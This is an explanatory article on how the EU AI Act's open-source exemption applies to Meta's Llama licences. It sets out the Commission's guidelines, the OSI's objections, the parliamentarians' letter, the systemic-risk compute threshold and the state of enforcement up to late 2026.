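Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 imposes transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A free chatbot built on Llama would have to meet Article 50 whatever its licence.

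Llama is a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many different tasks. Article 53(2) exempts the provider of such a model from some duties if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The table shows which duties remain, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

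| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
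| Evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not required | Applies |

The Commission explains that the two copyright-related duties still apply because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what a developer trained the model on or whether the developer respected authors' objections.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the open-source exemption excludes such models. *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, states that transparency and an open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk. Publishing the weights may reduce the need for documentation without making a dangerous model safe.

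### An exemption without a definition

The Act doesn't define "open source", as the law firm Orrick pointed out in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Recital 102 comes closest. It describes a licence under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model, and it allows the licence to require that they credit the provider and keep comparable distribution terms. It also lists the freedoms to "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve", which closely follow the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms. But it doesn't mention the Open Source Definition or the OSI, and it leaves unclear whether "freely" rules out a limit on users. Kazeeva, a researcher at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, criticised the exemption for AI systems as similarly imprecise.

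Jordan Maris, now Phipps's colleague at the Open Source Initiative, has written on its forum that he was responsible for creating the exemption. In a talk in Brussels, he described a young policy adviser in the European Parliament, evidently Maris himself, who made "the terrible mistake" of asking, late in the negotiations, what the Act would do about open source. He said that lawmakers had not defined the exemption precisely enough, and that one or two companies in particular had decided to exploit it.

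Soon after Maris joined the OSI, he and Phipps met one of Maris's former colleagues, who had worked on the law. Maris introduced Phipps as a director of the OSI and explained what the organisation did. The former colleague replied that they had passed a law exempting open source AI, and asked what that meant. Maris didn't tell the audience how Phipps answered.

Maris says lawmakers kept asking him the same question during his first month in the job. Meta had already answered, in effect, that an open-weight model is an open source model. Maris thinks this is absurd, but he could see why it appealed to lawmakers. They were worried about privacy and copyright in training data, and those problems disappeared if the data didn't have to be open. He also thought Meta's lobbyists were winning, partly because only about seven people were working on open source in Brussels.

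### The parliamentarians' letter

On April 10, 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament sent Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, a letter that the OSI hosts as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025). More than half of them were Social Democrats, but they included members of every group from the Left to the centre-right European People's Party. Maris had said in his talk that members were preparing such a letter with the OSI's support.

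The members wrote that Parliament had meant to exempt systems that anyone could use, study, modify and share "without restrictions on user or use case". They complained that a few very large companies were using the open-source label while imposing restrictions, and made two inaccurate claims about Llama's licence.

They claimed that Meta prohibits using Llama to train other AI systems. That was broadly true of Llama 2 and Llama 3, although the ban covered only other large language models. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, more than eight months before the letter.

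Their other claim, that a developer whose Llama-based product becomes a big success has to ask Meta for a special licence, is mistaken. The user threshold applies only to companies that were already above it when a Llama version came out, not to start-ups that grow past it later.

The members may have relied on old information, because the only source they cited on such restrictions was the OSI's 2023 complaint about Llama 2. They also missed a better argument, that the terms for Llama's multimodal models excluded their own constituents.

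Correcting these mistakes doesn't make Llama open source, since the threshold still denies some companies the rights that others get. But the mistakes matter in a letter about enforcement, because a regulator has to apply the law to the licence as written. The members also objected that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which smaller firms might need for their own compliance. They asked the Commission to clarify that such systems are not open source under the Act.

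### What paragraph 83 rules out

The Commission opened a consultation twelve days later and issued its guidelines on July 18, 2025. In a social media post that year, Phipps wrote that Llama "definitely fails to qualify" for the exemption and that paragraph 83 of the Commission's guidance makes this clear. He was evidently referring to these guidelines, whose paragraph 83 gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

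- limits to non-commercial or research use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions triggered by the number of users;
- requirements to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The example given for limits on user numbers is a licence that requires "additional licensing if monthly active users exceed a certain number". This is very close to Llama's 700-million-user clause. Meta could argue that its clause is different because it is based on users in a single month, regardless of later growth. That is unlikely to help, since a company above the limit in that month still has no right to use, modify or distribute the model without Meta's agreement. Under paragraph 78, a licence that lacks any one of these rights does not qualify.

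Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans also disqualifies it from the exemption, although paragraph 83 doesn't mention geography. The European Commission reads the right to modify a model as belonging to "anyone". It allows providers to check users' identities for safety, but not to discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that bars a start-up in Lyon from modifying the model can hardly satisfy an exemption meant to help the European economy. This objection applies only to the multimodal models, so the case against the text-only Llama 3.1 has to rest on the threshold.

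The ban on training other models with Llama 2 or Llama 3 also conflicts with the guidelines. Paragraph 80 says a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on distributing the model under the same or comparable conditions, and the ban is neither kind of term. The "Built with Llama" label is probably acceptable as attribution, but it is less clear whether Meta can also require the Llama name on a separate model trained on Llama's output.

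Phipps also raised monetisation, which is a separate ground for losing the exemption. Recital 103 excludes models that people have to pay for, and the Commission interprets payment broadly. Its examples include a licence that is free for academics but requires payment for commercial use or for "use over a certain scale". A developer who requires personal data before a download may also lose the exemption, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Developers can still sell optional support. Monetisation is a weaker argument against Llama than the threshold itself, because the licence sets no price for companies over the threshold, though Meta could ask for one when they apply for permission.

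Meta's two open-weight releases of 2026 have different licences. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence meets the Commission's licence conditions, but Muse Spark Open's almost certainly doesn't, because hosting companies need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million.

### Where the Commission and Phipps part ways

The guidelines support Phipps's conclusion about Llama, but not all of his view of open source. Paragraph 84 lets a licence restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be specific, proportionate and based on objective criteria, and must not unfairly target particular users. The Commission added this permission in the final version, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The permission is hard to reconcile with paragraph 80, which allows almost no restrictions on use.

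Parts of Llama's acceptable use policy could pass this test. The ban on planning terrorist attacks clearly could, and there is a reasonable case for barring an untested model from controlling an electricity grid. The ban on work with controlled substances is harder to defend because it also applies to a company lawfully developing a painkiller. Meta's practice of considering exceptions case by case, by email, doesn't look much like an objective criterion either.

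All of these bans would fail point 6 of the Open Source Definition and the test in Phipps's 2023 keynote, which allowed no restrictions on how people use the weights. So if Meta removed the user threshold and the European exclusion, and narrowed its list of banned uses, Llama could meet the Commission's licence conditions and still not be open source in Phipps's sense.

The OSI had earlier stopped the Act's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, from requiring acceptable use policies. Early drafts included the requirement, but after the OSI objected, the third draft, published in March 2025, made the policies optional for every developer. Maris argued that such policies make sense for a model offered as an online service but are practically unenforceable when people run it on their own machines. Soon afterwards, the guidelines allowed developers to choose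 to impose such restrictions.

The Commission is also more lenient about what a developer must release. It doesn't require the training data or training code, although the parliamentarians had complained about the lack of both. A model with downloadable weights and an MIT licence can therefore qualify without meeting the Open Source AI Definition. This is closer than the OSI would like to the idea of open source AI that Maris attributed to Meta, but the Commission requires a much freer licence than Llama's.

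Phipps's "definitely" is slightly too strong as a statement of law. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Meta could ask the court to adopt a looser reading of "free and open-source". But only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that relies on a different reading has to be ready to defend it in court.

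### The exemption as a motive for Meta

Even if Llama doesn't qualify, Meta may have hoped that it would. In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, Willison (2025) examined the theory that Meta calls Llama open source because the Act favours open source models without requiring a licence that the OSI accepts. He found the theory credible as a partial explanation, based on the wording of the Act, which he had searched with the help of a language model. He stressed that he was not a lawyer. The wording shows that Meta had an opportunity to benefit from the label, but it doesn't establish that Meta used the label for that reason.

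The strongest reason for doubt is how little the exemption is worth. It saves a developer two sets of documents and the appointment of a representative, which is a modest benefit for a company of Meta's size. And it isn't available at all for Meta's largest models. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens:

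6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is more than three times the Act's threshold, so even a perfect open-source licence wouldn't have exempted the model. The Hugging Face *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* cites a Stanford study that counted it among only eight models above the threshold in August 2024. The same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter version gives about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the exemption could have been of some use to Meta there.

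The dates are also awkward for the theory. Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, and Parliament didn't vote for the Act until March 2024. In an update to his post, Willison passed on a point from the analyst Steve O'Grady, who said that Facebook had been misusing the term since at least 2017, when React had a custom licence. (Facebook moved React to the MIT licence later that year.)

But a company can try to influence a law before it passes. In *Case-in-Point*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one contributor recalled that Meta's push for the term seemed to begin in Europe, where its French AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, were insisting on it. The contributor thought Meta was increasing its lobbying at the time, and that it was no coincidence that a draft with an open-source exemption appeared a few months later. This evidence is circumstantial, but it weakens the argument from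 dates. It also weakens the argument from the exemption's small value, since nobody in 2023 could know how narrow the final version would be.

Regulatory gain may have been one of several motives for Meta to call Llama open source. The label was also good publicity, and it appealed to developers whom Meta wanted to build on its models. Phipps's argument doesn't depend on Meta's motives, because it concerns whether the licence grants the necessary permissions.

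### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their availability and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, including Meta.

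Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. That includes Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, doesn't get this extra time. If its licence doesn't qualify for the exemption, Meta must already give the full documentation to the authorities and its business customers.

Losing the exemption doesn't make a model illegal, and the Act doesn't stop Meta from using the words "open source" in its marketing. Meta could call Llama open source and still comply with these rules by preparing the documents that the exemption would waive. It would break them only if it relied on the exemption and didn't prepare those documents. These provisions therefore give the Commission little power over openwashing itself.

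The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but don't suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption for open-source systems kept its wording. Its practical scope has narrowed slightly, however, because the amendments add a ban under Article 5 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and Article 5 also applies to open-source systems. When people get around a system's safeguards, the corrective measures expected of its provider depend partly on how the provider released it, including whether the release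 was open source.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Such a company could complain that a developer had wrongly claimed the exemption and withheld documentation. Meta may face closer questioning than most because it declined to sign the Code of Practice, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission warned in its guidelines that developers who don't follow the Code may receive more requests for information.

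Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. In the same month, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. The Commission is not known to have ruled on Llama's licence, and it has little reason to do so before the August 2027 deadline.
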